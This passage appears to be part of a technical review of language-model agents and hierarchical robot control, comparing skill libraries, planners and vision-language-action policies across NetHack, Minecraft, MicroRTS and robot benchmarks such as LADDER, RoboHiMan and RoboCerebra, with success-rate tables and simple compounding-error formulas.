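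ReAct does not require small actions, since the set A can contain anything the environment accepts. Yao and colleagues got one of their best results in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which a single command can pick up an object or walk to the sink. With only one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct's success rate there was 34 percentage points higher than the rate for agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. *ALRM* (2026) applies a ReAct-style loop to robot arms and lets the model call tools one by one or write code.

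It is less clear how much ReAct's thoughts help when the actions stay the same. *PTGPO* (2026), a paper about training language-model agents, reports that a small model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks with a plain prompt and 12.8% with ReAct. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in ALFWorld to prompt examples that closely resemble the test task, rather than to alternating thoughts and actions. The choice of model can matter more than the thoughts or the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, completed 60.3% of the tasks in the *PTGPO* comparison without training on them.

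### The same models with keys and with skills

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) changed only the size of the actions. They wrote CodeHack, a library of Python skills for NetHack such as exploring, fighting at close range and going down stairs. A skill stops when it finishes, or earlier if the player loses health or a new enemy comes within reach.

Fourteen language models then played NetHack in three ways: with key presses only, with 78 skills only, and with both. In every version, the model chose one action, read the result and chose again. The observations, the game settings and the prompt template were the same, apart from the list of available actions. Some of the models reasoned before each choice, as in ReAct, while others answered with the action straight away. The averages were:

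| | Key presses | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Tokens per game | 6.7 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

With skills, the models made almost three times as much progress as with key presses and needed about a fifth as many calls. GPT-5, the strongest model, reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games with skills and 3% with key presses. That gap is about as large as the one between MaestroMotif and its prompted baseline, although GPT-5 wrote no plan in advance.

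The two experiments are not directly comparable. MaestroMotif was instructed to go to the Mines, while Cupiał and colleagues recorded how often their agents got there during ordinary games. This difference probably also explains part of the gap for the Oracle's level, which MaestroMotif reached in 29% of games and GPT-5 with skills in 6%. GPT-5 is also newer than the Llama models that Klissarov and colleagues used.

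CodeHack's skills also contain a lot of human knowledge. They find paths on a remembered map and avoid traps, and their designers corrected them after watching people and GPT-5 use them. When the model played with key presses instead, it had to work all this out itself. The experiment therefore shows the value of good skills, but skills learned by trial and error may be less reliable.

In shorter tests on seven small custom levels built with MiniHack, which uses NetHack's rules, GPT-5's success rate was on average 55 percentage points higher with skills than with key presses. With skills, it almost always found the stairs in a set of rooms and corridors. On a level where it had to find a magic wand and use it to kill a minotaur, skills raised its success rate from 28% to 97%. The hardest level combined a maze, a river of lava and a minotaur. GPT-5 never completed it with key presses but did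 so in 25% of attempts with skills.

Key presses are still useful when the library lacks a skill. In one game, GPT-5 got into a vault, and a guard told it to drop its gold. CodeHack has no skill for dropping gold, so GPT-5 tried several useless actions before it dropped the gold with key presses, walked out and went back to exploring with skills. When Cupiał and colleagues removed whole groups of skills, models that could also press keys usually lost less progress than models limited to skills. But adding key presses to skills more than doubled the cost, and GPT-5 sometimes pressed keys aimlessly.

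### Whether stronger models need skills

If better models could play well with key presses, the advantage of skills would shrink. In 2024, *BALROG* found that models did reasonably well on its easier games but were all very far from solving NetHack. They also failed to use knowledge they had, which *BALROG* calls a "knowing-doing gap".

*BALROG* scores Crafter by the percentage of milestones that a model reaches, such as collecting a resource or making a tool. NetHack has no such list, so the benchmark uses records of human games. If d is the deepest dungeon level a model reaches and x its highest experience level, then

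progress = max( p_depth(d), p_experience(x) )

where each p is the estimated chance that a human player who gets that far goes on to win. A score of 2% therefore means that the model reached a point from which about one human player in fifty would win.

Cupiał and colleagues used the same measure, so their results show how it changes with stronger models:

| Model | Progress with key presses | Progress with skills | Deepest level with key presses | Deepest level with skills |
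|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.10% | 0.88% | 1.06 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.76% | 2.24% | 1.05 | 3.09 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 1.31% | 3.41% | 1.59 | 4.28 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78% | 4.64% | 1.50 | 5.73 |

Stronger models play better with key presses, but they also gain more from skills than weaker models do. The difference in progress between skills and key presses grew from 0.8 percentage points for the smallest Llama model to 2.9 for GPT-5. The ratio between the two scores fell from about 9 to 2.6, because the smallest model made almost no progress with key presses. With key presses, GPT-5 never left the first dungeon level in about two thirds of its games, so most of its progress probably came from gaining experience there.

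As of GPT-5, stronger models had not made skills unnecessary in NetHack. But GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models, and a newer one such as GPT-6 Astra might do much better with key presses.

Tests on robots have had similar results. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *CaP-X* (2026) introduced a test of how well models write code to control robots. Even the strongest models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed most of its tasks without high-level building blocks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

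### The same skills with different planners

The opposite experiment keeps the skills fixed and changes how the model plans. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) does this on 71 Minecraft tasks, from making a wooden door to finding a diamond. The same neural network, trained to imitate recorded play, carried out every planner's subgoals.

The paper's own planner, DEPS, first writes a complete plan. If a skill fails, DEPS gives the language model a description of the situation, such as what the player is carrying. The model explains what was wrong with the plan, for example that it called for mining with the wrong pickaxe, and then writes a new plan.

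DEPS also has a selector, a small trained network that chooses among subgoals that could come next in any order. For each subgoal g, the selector predicts the remaining time μ(g, s) from the current state s and assigns the probability

p(g | s) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ_h exp(−μ(h, s))

where the sum runs over all the available subgoals h. If the predictions for killing a sheep and killing a cow were 1 and 3, the selector would choose the sheep with a probability of 88%.

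Wang and colleagues compared DEPS with five other planners. The one most like ReAct was Inner Monologue, in which the model reads feedback about its last subgoal before it continues. In another, Code as Policies, the model writes a program. The average success rates included:

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A single plan, written at the start | 15.4% |
| Inner Monologue | 21.6% |
| Code as Policies | 25.8% |
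| DEPS without its selector | 39.4% |
| DEPS | 48.6% |

DEPS almost doubled the success rate of the best alternative, so planning can make a large difference even when the skills are the same. But the comparison was not completely controlled, because DEPS and Code as Policies used one OpenAI model and Inner Monologue another, and only DEPS had a selector trained on recorded play. These models are now out of date, and a current one would make fewer mistakes in its first plan.

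Limiting how often DEPS could revise its plan gives the most useful evidence on planning ahead. Wang and colleagues report success rates for eight groups of tasks, which average about 16% with no revision, 27% with one and 49% with no limit when weighted by the number of tasks in each group. In this experiment, the gain came from reacting to failures, and without revision DEPS did little better than the simplest planner.

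Better planning did not make up for weak skills. DEPS found a diamond in 0.6% of attempts in Minecraft, compared with 50% in a text version of the game that needs no skill network because every possible step succeeds.

*Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes PLAP, a system that falls between planning ahead and choosing one action at a time. PLAP plays MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build armies and fight. Every 100 steps, a language model reads the situation and writes a list of skills with details filled in, such as which type of unit should attack which type of enemy. A 2,000-step game therefore takes 20 model calls. The five hand-written skills recompute their next move at every step, so units can respond to the enemy between calls.

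Cui and colleagues tested four language models with four kinds of prompt against five existing bots. Scores ranged from −5 (losing every match) to 5 (winning every match). The 16 combinations averaged 0.91, a score that would rank third among the bots. Two combinations, both with worked examples and expert tips in the prompt, scored higher than CoacAI, the winner of a 2020 competition.

The models had probably not memorized good strategies for MicroRTS, since only two of eight could answer any of five simple questions about the game in a separate check. The prompt explained the rules, however, and the skills handled details such as walking to a mineral field and bringing the resources back. Cui and colleagues did not test the same models with the game's basic actions, so their results show that the combination works but not how much the skills contribute.

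### One robot movement at a time

GPT-Policy, running on GPT-6 Astra, had the highest success rate of all the systems in *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark with robot tasks of up to ten stages. GPT-Policy, which Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, is a ReAct-style system that never writes a complete plan. *LADDER* describes its plan as just the next tool call. If choosing one action at a time were itself the problem, such a system should do badly on long robot tasks.

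Cheng and colleagues write its loop as

a_t ~ π_θ(· | T, c_t, o_t, f_{t−1})
(o_{t+1}, f_t) = E(a_t, o_t)

The vision-language model π_θ receives the instruction T, the context c_t, the latest camera images and robot state o_t, and the result f_{t−1} of the last request. It then chooses a request a_t, which consists of a tool and its settings. The robot system E carries out the request and returns a new observation and a report. A movement request also includes a short note describing the model's observations and planned action, much like a thought in ReAct.

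The model has three main tools. It can move the gripper to a given position and angle, move it through a series of positions, or open and close it. A conventional controller works out the path and the joint angles, checks that the arm can reach the requested position to within a few millimetres, and keeps the movement within the speed limits. If a request fails these checks, the model receives an error and can try something else.

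To pick up a mug, the model might move the gripper above the mug, lower the gripper, close it and lift it. The model makes four requests, while the arm's motors receive a long stream of commands. *LADDER* classifies these tools as motion primitives, but each does less than a ready-made grasping routine, so the model still has to choose where to grip the mug and from which angle.

GPT-Policy's results show that a strong model can complete long tasks by choosing one action at a time, provided that something else turns each choice into a smooth movement. They also suggest that stronger models can work with smaller actions than before, since the *CaP-X* tests a few months earlier found that models usually needed larger building blocks. However, the results don't prove that action size explains GPT-Policy's success, because several of the systems it was compared with in *LADDER* used a different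 model.

However, choosing every movement is slow. With a video of a person picking up a towel as a guide, GPT-Policy averaged 77 decisions and 19 minutes per attempt at the same task, or about 15 seconds per decision. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) therefore proposes larger tools that combine several phases of a movement, so the model chooses a complete motion and then checks the result.

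### What planning ahead adds

Most of the planners' lead over ReAct in NetHack probably comes from their skills, since GPT-5 gained about as much from CodeHack's skills without planning ahead. Skills probably explain most of the lead in Craftax too, but nobody has separated their effect from that of planning there, and CODE-SHARP's planner could also read the game's source code.

There is much less evidence that planning ahead raises the success rate when the skills are the same. In the Minecraft experiments, Code as Policies did only slightly better than Inner Monologue, and the difference may have come from the language models. A plan that doesn't respond to what happens during the task can be a disadvantage, as DEPS without revisions and CODE-SHARP's fixed step lists suggest. MaestroMotif's programs avoid this problem because they react to events much as a ReAct agent does, but without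 calling the model.

The clearest benefit of planning ahead is therefore lower cost. Even with skills, GPT-5 used about 2 million tokens per NetHack game, which cost $6.44. One of MaestroMotif's programs costs a few cents to write and can be reused in every game.

A program may also be better at keeping track of long instructions. CodeHack's prompt contains only the last five turns, the two latest observations, and a summary of the map, so a model could easily lose count of the monsters it has defeated, while a program would not. Researchers could measure this benefit by giving one current model MaestroMotif's five skills and comparing a program with step-by-step choices. The two methods would probably do about equally well at reaching the Gnomish Mines, but the program should do better on Golden Exit, which requires such a count.

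## Robot experiments that change one component at a time

In the game experiments, the planner and the skills often changed together, so it was hard to tell which made the difference. Robot researchers have more often replaced one part and kept the rest fixed. Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the main study of this kind on planners that write instructions for a VLA.

### Fifteen tabletop tasks

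Hu and colleagues gave their simulated ALOHA robot five short tasks, five long ones and five with indirect instructions. The short tasks need one placement, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and the long ones need two or three, such as putting three cubes into the green cup. The indirect instructions require some inference, as in "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Even the long tasks are only moderately long compared with those in *LADDER*, which need up to ten placements.

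The robot tried each task 200 times, with two minutes per attempt, so every average is calculated from 1,000 attempts. Even so, differences of three or four percentage points may be due to chance.

The standard system combined Gemini 2.5 Flash, set to reason before answering, with a 3-billion-parameter VLA trained only on recordings from real robots. The planner issued an instruction every eight seconds. It received a camera image and a written description of the scene, including the simulator's record of which objects were touching. Each row below the first changes one part of this system.

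| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner: Flash without reasoning | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite (smaller) without reasoning | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite with reasoning | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Planner: Pro (larger) with reasoning | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| VLA: 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
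| VLA: 1 billion parameters, trained further in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| Switching: success check | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Switching: duration predicted by the planner | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Scene: image only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Scene: image and plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Scene: image and description based on object positions | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
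| Memory: summary of the current episode | 71.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| Memory: summary of ten earlier episodes | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

### Planner size and VLA size

Reasoning before each answer helped the small planner, Flash-Lite, most. It gained 9.5 percentage points on long tasks and 16.7 on indirect ones. Flash gained 5.3 points on long tasks but less than one on indirect ones, perhaps because it could already identify the sourest fruit, for example, without that step.

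Planner size made little difference. With reasoning switched on, Flash-Lite did at least as well as Pro on all three kinds of task. Hu and colleagues suggest that these tasks require no more knowledge than the smallest model has, and that larger models might matter more for tasks such as operating an unfamiliar coffee machine. They found the same pattern on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, where Qwen3-VL planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% of the time. Those differences could be due to chance.

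A much larger study found that a stronger planner can help when the planner has more to do. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran more than 470,000 simulated attempts in which models wrote programs that could call a VLA, locate objects in three dimensions or use motion primitives. The models that coded best improved most over the VLA alone. One test moved objects from their usual positions, which cut the success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, from over 95% to about 25%. Weaker models still did best by calling the VLA, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better by writing programs that located the objects and moved the gripper directly. In Hu and colleagues' tasks, the planner only has to name the next object and its destination, so a small model is enough.

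Changing the VLA had a larger effect. The 3-billion-parameter version beat the 1-billion one by 12 points on short tasks and 11 on long ones. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger model following instructions better.

### Timing and information

A success check improved on the eight-second timer by 5 points on long tasks and 8 points on indirect ones. Letting the planner predict how long each instruction would take worked worse than the timer.

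The verifier in this test could read the simulator's exact state, so Hu and colleagues also deliberately added errors to its answers. Errors in 10% of checks did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did great damage because the planner moved on with the job unfinished. Missed successes did less damage because the simulated errors were independent, so the next check usually corrected them. But a real verifier that can't see a banana behind a bowl may make the same mistake at every check.

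In *RUIBench* (2026), Bai, Zeng and colleagues tested leading models on 30 robot tasks and found that the models often reported success when the task had visibly failed.

Descriptions of the scene helped only when they contained the right information. A plain description, written by the model from the same image, made no difference on short tasks and lowered success on indirect ones by 6 points. Having the model first mark each object's position from the same image raised success on long tasks by 9 points over the image alone. The simulator's contact information raised success by nearly 14 points. It is hard to judge from a picture whether the gripper is touching a mug, and the planner needs that information before it commands the robot to lift.

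Remembering more of the current episode made almost no difference. The robot completed between 57.8% and 59.9% of long tasks whether it kept one, three, five or all past exchanges. Everything that matters in these scenes stays visible on the table, so there is little to remember. But on tasks that depend on earlier events, such as where someone hid an object, Lai and colleagues found that a planner given the full video did much better than one given two frames.

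Practice on the tested task did help. With summaries of ten earlier episodes, success on long tasks rose from 52.4% to 60.0%.

The standard system's score on long tasks is 52.4% in five of the published tables but 58.2% in the table on memory length. Flash-Lite also has a score of 58.2%, with the same standard error, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake. If 58.2% is correct, the success check did not improve the score on long tasks, and the summaries of earlier episodes improved it very little. Each still added about 8 points on indirect tasks, where the tables are consistent.

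### The best combination

Hu and colleagues then combined the best options and compared the result with two simpler systems. In the first, a "naive" hierarchy, the planner had no reasoning or memory and received only the image, and a timer triggered its switches. In the second, the VLA received the whole task as its instruction.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect tasks | Real robot |
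|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 fruits |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 fruits |
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |

A naive planner added nothing on short tasks and 15 points on long ones, where the better design added another 26. The measured benefit of using a planner can therefore vary greatly with how carefully the planning system is built.

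The 67.1% is an optimistic figure for a real robot, because the best simulated system had contact information that a robot with only cameras lacks, a verifier that could read the simulator's state, and ten practice episodes on each task. For the real ALOHA robot, Hu and colleagues replaced the contact information with object positions estimated from images and used a verifier without access to a simulator.

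The real-robot test was five attempts at placing three fruits on plates of matching colour. The best hierarchy's lead over the VLA alone is too large to be likely by chance. Its lead over the naive hierarchy is only three fruits. If each fruit were an independent attempt, two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested whether these design choices would still matter with a better VLA by replacing the VLA with a scripted controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly. The full system completed about 95% of a set of hard long tasks, but removing parts of the planner's side could reduce success to nearly zero. This shows that reliable skills can't make up for the wrong instructions, though the test probably exaggerates the effect. The script did nothing when it couldn't parse a command, whereas a VLA would at least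 produce some action.

### Why narrow training hurts

Hu and colleagues trained the smaller VLA further on demonstrations from the same simulator they used for testing, and its success rate on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%, the worst result in the first table.

Clumsier movements explain only part of this. If each placement succeeded independently at the rate seen in the short tasks, the VLA would complete roughly 37% of the long tasks before the extra training and 27% after it. The first estimate is close to the real result, but the second is far too high. Hu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a loss of steerability, the ability to respond correctly to different instructions, including slightly reworded ones.

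One experiment tested this explanation on LIBERO by training π0.5 further on a single instruction. The success rate of the whole hierarchy fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. In the same set of tests, the VLA without a planner succeeded 43.3% of the time, so the narrow training lowered the success rate by more than the planner had raised it.

The training objective helps to explain why. If all the recordings carry the same instruction l*, training minimises

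L = −E[ log π(a | o, l*) ]

This loss depends only on what the network does when it receives l*. A network that ignores its instruction can score just as well as one that uses it, and nothing in the new data preserves the right response to any other instruction. In the extreme case, the skill's factor π_skill(a | o, l) becomes π_skill(a | o), and the formula for the whole system reduces to

Σ_l π_skill(a | o) · π_planner(l | m, g) = π_skill(a | o)

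because the planner's probabilities add up to 1. The planner then has no influence on the robot, however good its instructions are.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) observed nearly this extreme in *Breaking Lock-In*. They trained π0.5 on 80 or 100 recordings per task, then changed part of the instruction. A model trained with one existing method, which blends the new weights with the original ones to limit forgetting, put the green mug on the plate in 20 of 20 attempts with the trained instruction. It succeeded in 0 of 20 when asked for the red or blue mug. Over seven such tasks, it succeeded in 131 of 140 attempts with the trained instruction and 12 with a changed one. In a block-stacking test of a model given ordinary further training, the network's attention stayed on the same block whichever one the instruction named.

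Their remedy has two parts. During training, a penalty keeps the part of the network that processes images close to its original weights. When the robot runs, the network computes its movement under both the trained instruction and the new one, and exaggerates the difference:

v = v_trained + w · (v_new − v_trained)

Here v is the direction in which the network adjusts a draft movement, and w sets the strength of the correction. With both parts, the robot followed the changed instructions in 106 of 140 attempts. The method requires the trained instruction in advance, and Huang and colleagues have not tested it on longer tasks.

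Training on more varied instructions has the opposite effect. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) expanded 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands, including "move left" and "grasp the object at" a given point in the image. When a person took the planner's place, the robot succeeded almost every time if the person could use any of these commands, but did worse if the person could use only ordinary task descriptions. The robot could already make the necessary movements, but ordinary descriptions were too vague to specify them.

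In one of their examples, the robot reached for a mushroom instead of a hammer. A planner limited to subtask commands detected the mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same error again. With the wider range of commands, the planner could command the robot to move right and up to the handle. *FineVLA* (2026) also reports gains on a real robot from more detailed training instructions. The robot's score for choosing an object of the right colour rose from 22 to 40, and its score for the right pose rose from 24 to 47.

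A low-level policy may ignore a planner's output even when the planner sends positions instead of words. In the system described in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the planner's waypoints had almost no influence on the final movement because the image and the instruction outweighed them.

The relevant test when choosing skills for a planner is how well they perform on the instructions the planner will generate, because a policy can score perfectly on the instruction it was trained on and still be useless in a hierarchy.

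### Supplying the correct plan

Hu and colleagues never gave the robot a correct plan, so their results don't show how many failures came from bad planning. Two benchmarks from 2025 measure this.

In *RoboHiMan*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 12 longer tasks from short skills, such as opening a drawer and putting a block inside, and varied the colours, sizes and lighting. They tested four low-level policies alone and with a rule-based planner, which used annotated steps and moved to the next one when the gripper's contact with an object changed. They also paired one of the policies, RVT-2, with a planner based on Qwen2.5-VL, and tested that planner separately on recorded images.

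In *RoboCerebra*, Han, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used simulated household tasks that averaged nine steps. They changed the planner but kept the same VLA, OpenVLA, which they had trained on individual steps. Their success rate is the share of required changes to objects that the robot achieved, so it gives partial credit.

| Experiment | No planner | Foundation-model planner | Correct steps supplied |
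|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboHiMan*, RVT-2 policy, largest training set | 0.0% | 1.3% | 39.5% |
| *RoboCerebra*, GPT-4o planner | 4.6% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, long tasks | 25.3% | 40.6% to 67.1% | Not tested |

All three studies found that the same low-level policy does better on long tasks when it receives suitable instructions one at a time. They also found that the policy limited how well the robots could do. Even with the correct steps, the robot in *RoboHiMan* failed about 60% of the time, and the one in *RoboCerebra* left three quarters of the required changes undone.

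The experiments differ on how much the planner's quality matters. In *RoboHiMan*, it accounted for almost all of the difference between 1.3% and 39.5%. Tested alone, the Qwen planner chose the right step for only 30.5% of the images from the longer tasks. A planner with that accuracy would make four correct choices in a row about 0.9% of the time if its errors were independent. The Qwen planner was a 7-billion-parameter model trained further on a small set of robot recordings, whereas Hu and colleagues used general-purpose models that could reason before choosing a step. Planner size probably matters a great deal until the planner usually gets the next step right, and little after that.

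In *RoboCerebra*, using a stronger planner improved the score more than adding images did. GPT-4o scored 16.0% with images and 15.1% without them, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 11.2%. Monitoring progress and keeping a memory raised GPT-4o's score only to 16.6%. However, Han and colleagues fixed the points at which every planner moved to the next step, so monitoring could do little to improve the timing. Memory may also have been of little use because, according to *RMBench* (2026), *RoboCerebra* keeps the information needed for its tasks in view throughout, although Han and colleagues designed some tasks to test memory.

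The scores without a planner probably understate how well the low-level policies could perform. *RoboHiMan* trained the policies on instructions for each stage, but gave them the full task description when testing them alone. Even on the short tasks, RVT-2 alone had a success rate of only 11.7%, compared with 60.3% when the rule-based planner supplied the stages. Much of the planner's advantage therefore came from giving the policy the kind of instruction it had learned to follow.

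The advantage also appeared on a real robot. With π0.5 as the policy and steps written by a person, successes on four longer tasks rose from 7 to 19 out of 40 attempts. When the team added distracting objects, moved objects or interfered during the task, successes rose from 4 to 11 out of 40.

### Slow planners and missing baselines

The improvements that Hu and colleagues recommend all require extra model computation, which would take time on a real robot. Their study used static scenes and did not penalize that delay.

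*RUIBench* includes the model's delay in its simulations by making every reply take eight seconds while the rest of the scene keeps moving. Some events last only 16 to 20 seconds, so two replies can use up nearly all the available time. Changing only the kinds of command Claude Opus 5.5 could give, and whether it could combine them into programs, moved its success rate from 45% to 81%. Bai and colleagues conclude that a good design avoids unnecessary decisions but still returns essential feedback.

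Programs written before the task starts avoid most of the wait for the model. On a set of memory tasks, Lai and colleagues found that such programs finished in 31 to 35 seconds per episode, while systems that called the model during the task took 43 to 327 seconds. The programs also succeeded more often than planners that issued one subgoal at a time, partly because the model had revised them after failures in training episodes.

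None of the three studies that compare a VLA with and without a planner includes a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the tested task. The VLA that completed 25.3% of the long tasks was trained on short recordings from other robots and scenes, so it is a weak stand-in for such a policy. In *RoboHiMan*, the policies were trained on recordings of four of the longer tasks and still completed almost none without a planner, but they had only five recordings of each task in its standard form, plus one for each variation. A direct comparison would train a VLA by trial and error to put all the cubes into the green cup, and would count the planner's ten practice episodes as part of its training.

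## Where chains of skills break on long tasks

The robot tasks of Hu and colleagues needed at most three placements. On longer tasks, a robot with fairly reliable skills can still have little chance of finishing. If each stage succeeds with probability p and no stage affects another, the robot completes all n stages with probability

P(n) = p^n

With p = 0.85, a robot would place five objects in a row in only about 44% of attempts.

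Retries should help a great deal. Suppose the robot notices every failure and tries each failed stage once more. A stage then fails only if both attempts fail, so p becomes 1 − (1 − p)² and

P(n) = [1 − (1 − p)²]^n

For p = 0.85, each stage now succeeds with probability 0.9775, and all five succeed with probability 0.89.

This second formula assumes that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. More generally, if the system notices a failure with probability d and the retry succeeds with probability q, a stage succeeds with probability

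p + (1 − p) · d · q

If the verifier misses one failure in ten (d = 0.9) and retries are as good as first attempts, the robot still finishes all five stages 84% of the time. If the verifier is perfect but retries work only 20% of the time (q = 0.2), the robot finishes 53% of the time. q could realistically be low, because the cause of a failure, such as a handle that faces away from the gripper, is often still there on the second attempt.

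### Tasks with one to ten subgoals

*LADDER* tests these predictions with 145 simulated tasks of one to ten subgoals, each a single placement. Most tasks belong to a series set in the same scene. The first might be to put a carrot on a plate, the second to put a carrot and a spoon there, and so on. Objects stay the same size throughout a series, so a carrot is no harder to grip in a long task than in a short one. Scripted controllers completed every layout, so all the tasks are physically possible.

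The tasks fall into eight categories. In some, the robot must sort objects into different containers, leave certain objects alone, or move an object to one place and then another. Each system attempted 2,024 episodes with two kinds of robot arm. The VLAs had learned from recordings of short tasks on real robots and had no training on the benchmark.

Five of the systems put a planner above a VLA. Two have no verifier. One moves to the next subgoal when a timer runs out, and the other when the gripper opens after holding something. A third combines the gripper signal with a verifier, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which checks the scene, and the robot retries if the subgoal is unfinished. VoLo also checks the scene and can rewrite the rest of its plan. The fifth system is given the correct subgoals and reads the simulator's record of what is complete, which a real robot would not have.

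Four other systems use motion primitives or a conventional motion planner instead of a VLA. CaP-X writes Python programs, while TiPToP makes a complete plan, including the arm's path, before it moves. PSP-Agent lists the subgoals and carries them out with tools for picking, placing and pushing. GPT-Policy chooses one movement at a time.

The table combines the three parts of the benchmark. The prediction raises each system's success rate on one-subgoal tasks to the fifth power.

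| System | 1 subgoal | 2 subgoals | 5 subgoals | Prediction for 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 85.4% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 45% | 11.0% |
| VLA, planner and timer | 83.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 40% | 18.4% |
| VLA, planner and gripper signal | 81.3% | 54.9% | 7.4% | 35% | 21.7% |
| VLA, planner and verifier | 80.2% | 58.4% | 8.3% | 33% | 25.0% |
| VoLo | 79.2% | 57.6% | 5.1% | 31% | 25.3% |
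| VLA, correct subgoals and perfect verifier | 80.2% | 64.7% | 11.1% | 33% | 29.6% |
| TiPToP | 58.3% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 7% | 9.4% |
| CaP-X | 70.8% | 50.8% | 8.8% | 18% | 25.0% |
| PSP-Agent | 80.2% | 71.5% | 27.3% | 33% | 40.1% |
| GPT-Policy | 89.6% | 86.4% | 51.9% | 58% | 62.0% |

The success rate of the VLA alone falls much faster than the formula predicts. With two subgoals, the predicted rate is about 73%, but the actual rate is 26.9%. Compounding errors can't explain such an early drop. The likelier cause, as in *RoboHiMan*, is that the instruction is longer than those in the VLA's training data. Giving the VLA one subgoal at a time, using only a timer to switch between them, nearly doubles its success rate on these tasks.

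With a planner and verifier, the result for two subgoals is close to the prediction (58.4% against 64%), but the result for five is far below the prediction. The formula uses a constant p, but p falls as tasks grow. This system completes 80% of subgoals in one-subgoal tasks but only about 48% in five-subgoal tasks.

Part of the decline comes from a change in the mix of tasks. In every one-subgoal task, the robot has to move one object to one place, while longer tasks can require a strict order or repeated trips. In the hardest category, the robot has to return objects to a container they have already left. Most of those tasks have at least six subgoals, and the systems with a VLA completed only 2.3% of them on average. Longer tasks also have more objects on the table.

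The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because GPT-Policy and PSP-Agent were tested on the same tasks, and their success rates at five subgoals were within about six percentage points of the formula's predictions. At ten subgoals, GPT-Policy succeeded 39% of the time, slightly above the prediction. Something about the systems with a VLA makes each additional subgoal harder.

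The planner helps most when an instruction is logically complicated. On tasks where the robot must leave some objects alone, the VLA succeeded 0.6% of the time by itself and 39.3% with a planner and verifier. When the task was to move several identical objects, the rates were almost the same (29.7% by itself and 30.5% with the planner and verifier).

### Good plans and poor scene tracking

*LADDER* tested planning separately from movement by giving ten models still images of the tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did best at breaking an instruction into subgoals, with exactly the right list for 93.1% of 145 scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 91.0%.

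Tracking the scene was harder. For each of 562 images from partly completed episodes, the models had to judge which of the task's subgoals were already complete. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got every answer right for 70.8% of the images. This is a strict test, since a model that judged each of five subgoals correctly 93% of the time would get all five right in only about 70% of cases.

The verifier makes errors of this kind during an episode. Over 23,145 checks, Gemini 3.7 Flash, acting as the verifier, was right 88.6% of the time when it marked a subgoal complete, but it detected only 61.8% of completed subgoals. Erring towards missed successes is sensible, since Hu and colleagues found that false reports of success do more damage, but it wastes time when the robot keeps working on a finished subgoal.

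Without a verifier, the most common problem was moving on too early. The system with the gripper signal lost 33% of its subgoals because it moved on before finishing them and never went back, and the system with the timer lost 43% this way. Adding a verifier to the gripper signal cut the loss to 3.4%.

However, task success rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%, and the share of subgoals left undone at the end fell only from about 55% to 53%. With the verifier, the robot kept trying to move an object after a failed attempt instead of abandoning it, and often ran out of time before it reached the others. About 22% of subgoals were left undone because the plan never got to them.

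More time would probably not have helped much. The system with a verifier completed 42.1% of subgoals in the first half of the time allowed and only another 7.4% in the second half. Videos showed the VLA moving aimlessly as it tried to reach an object. In the retry formula, the verifier raised d, but q was too low for this to matter much.

The system with correct subgoals and a perfect verifier still failed 70% of all tasks and 89% of those with five subgoals, which confirms that physical execution was the main limit. For this VLA, perfect planning and checking raised the success rate by only 4.5 percentage points over the ordinary planner and verifier.

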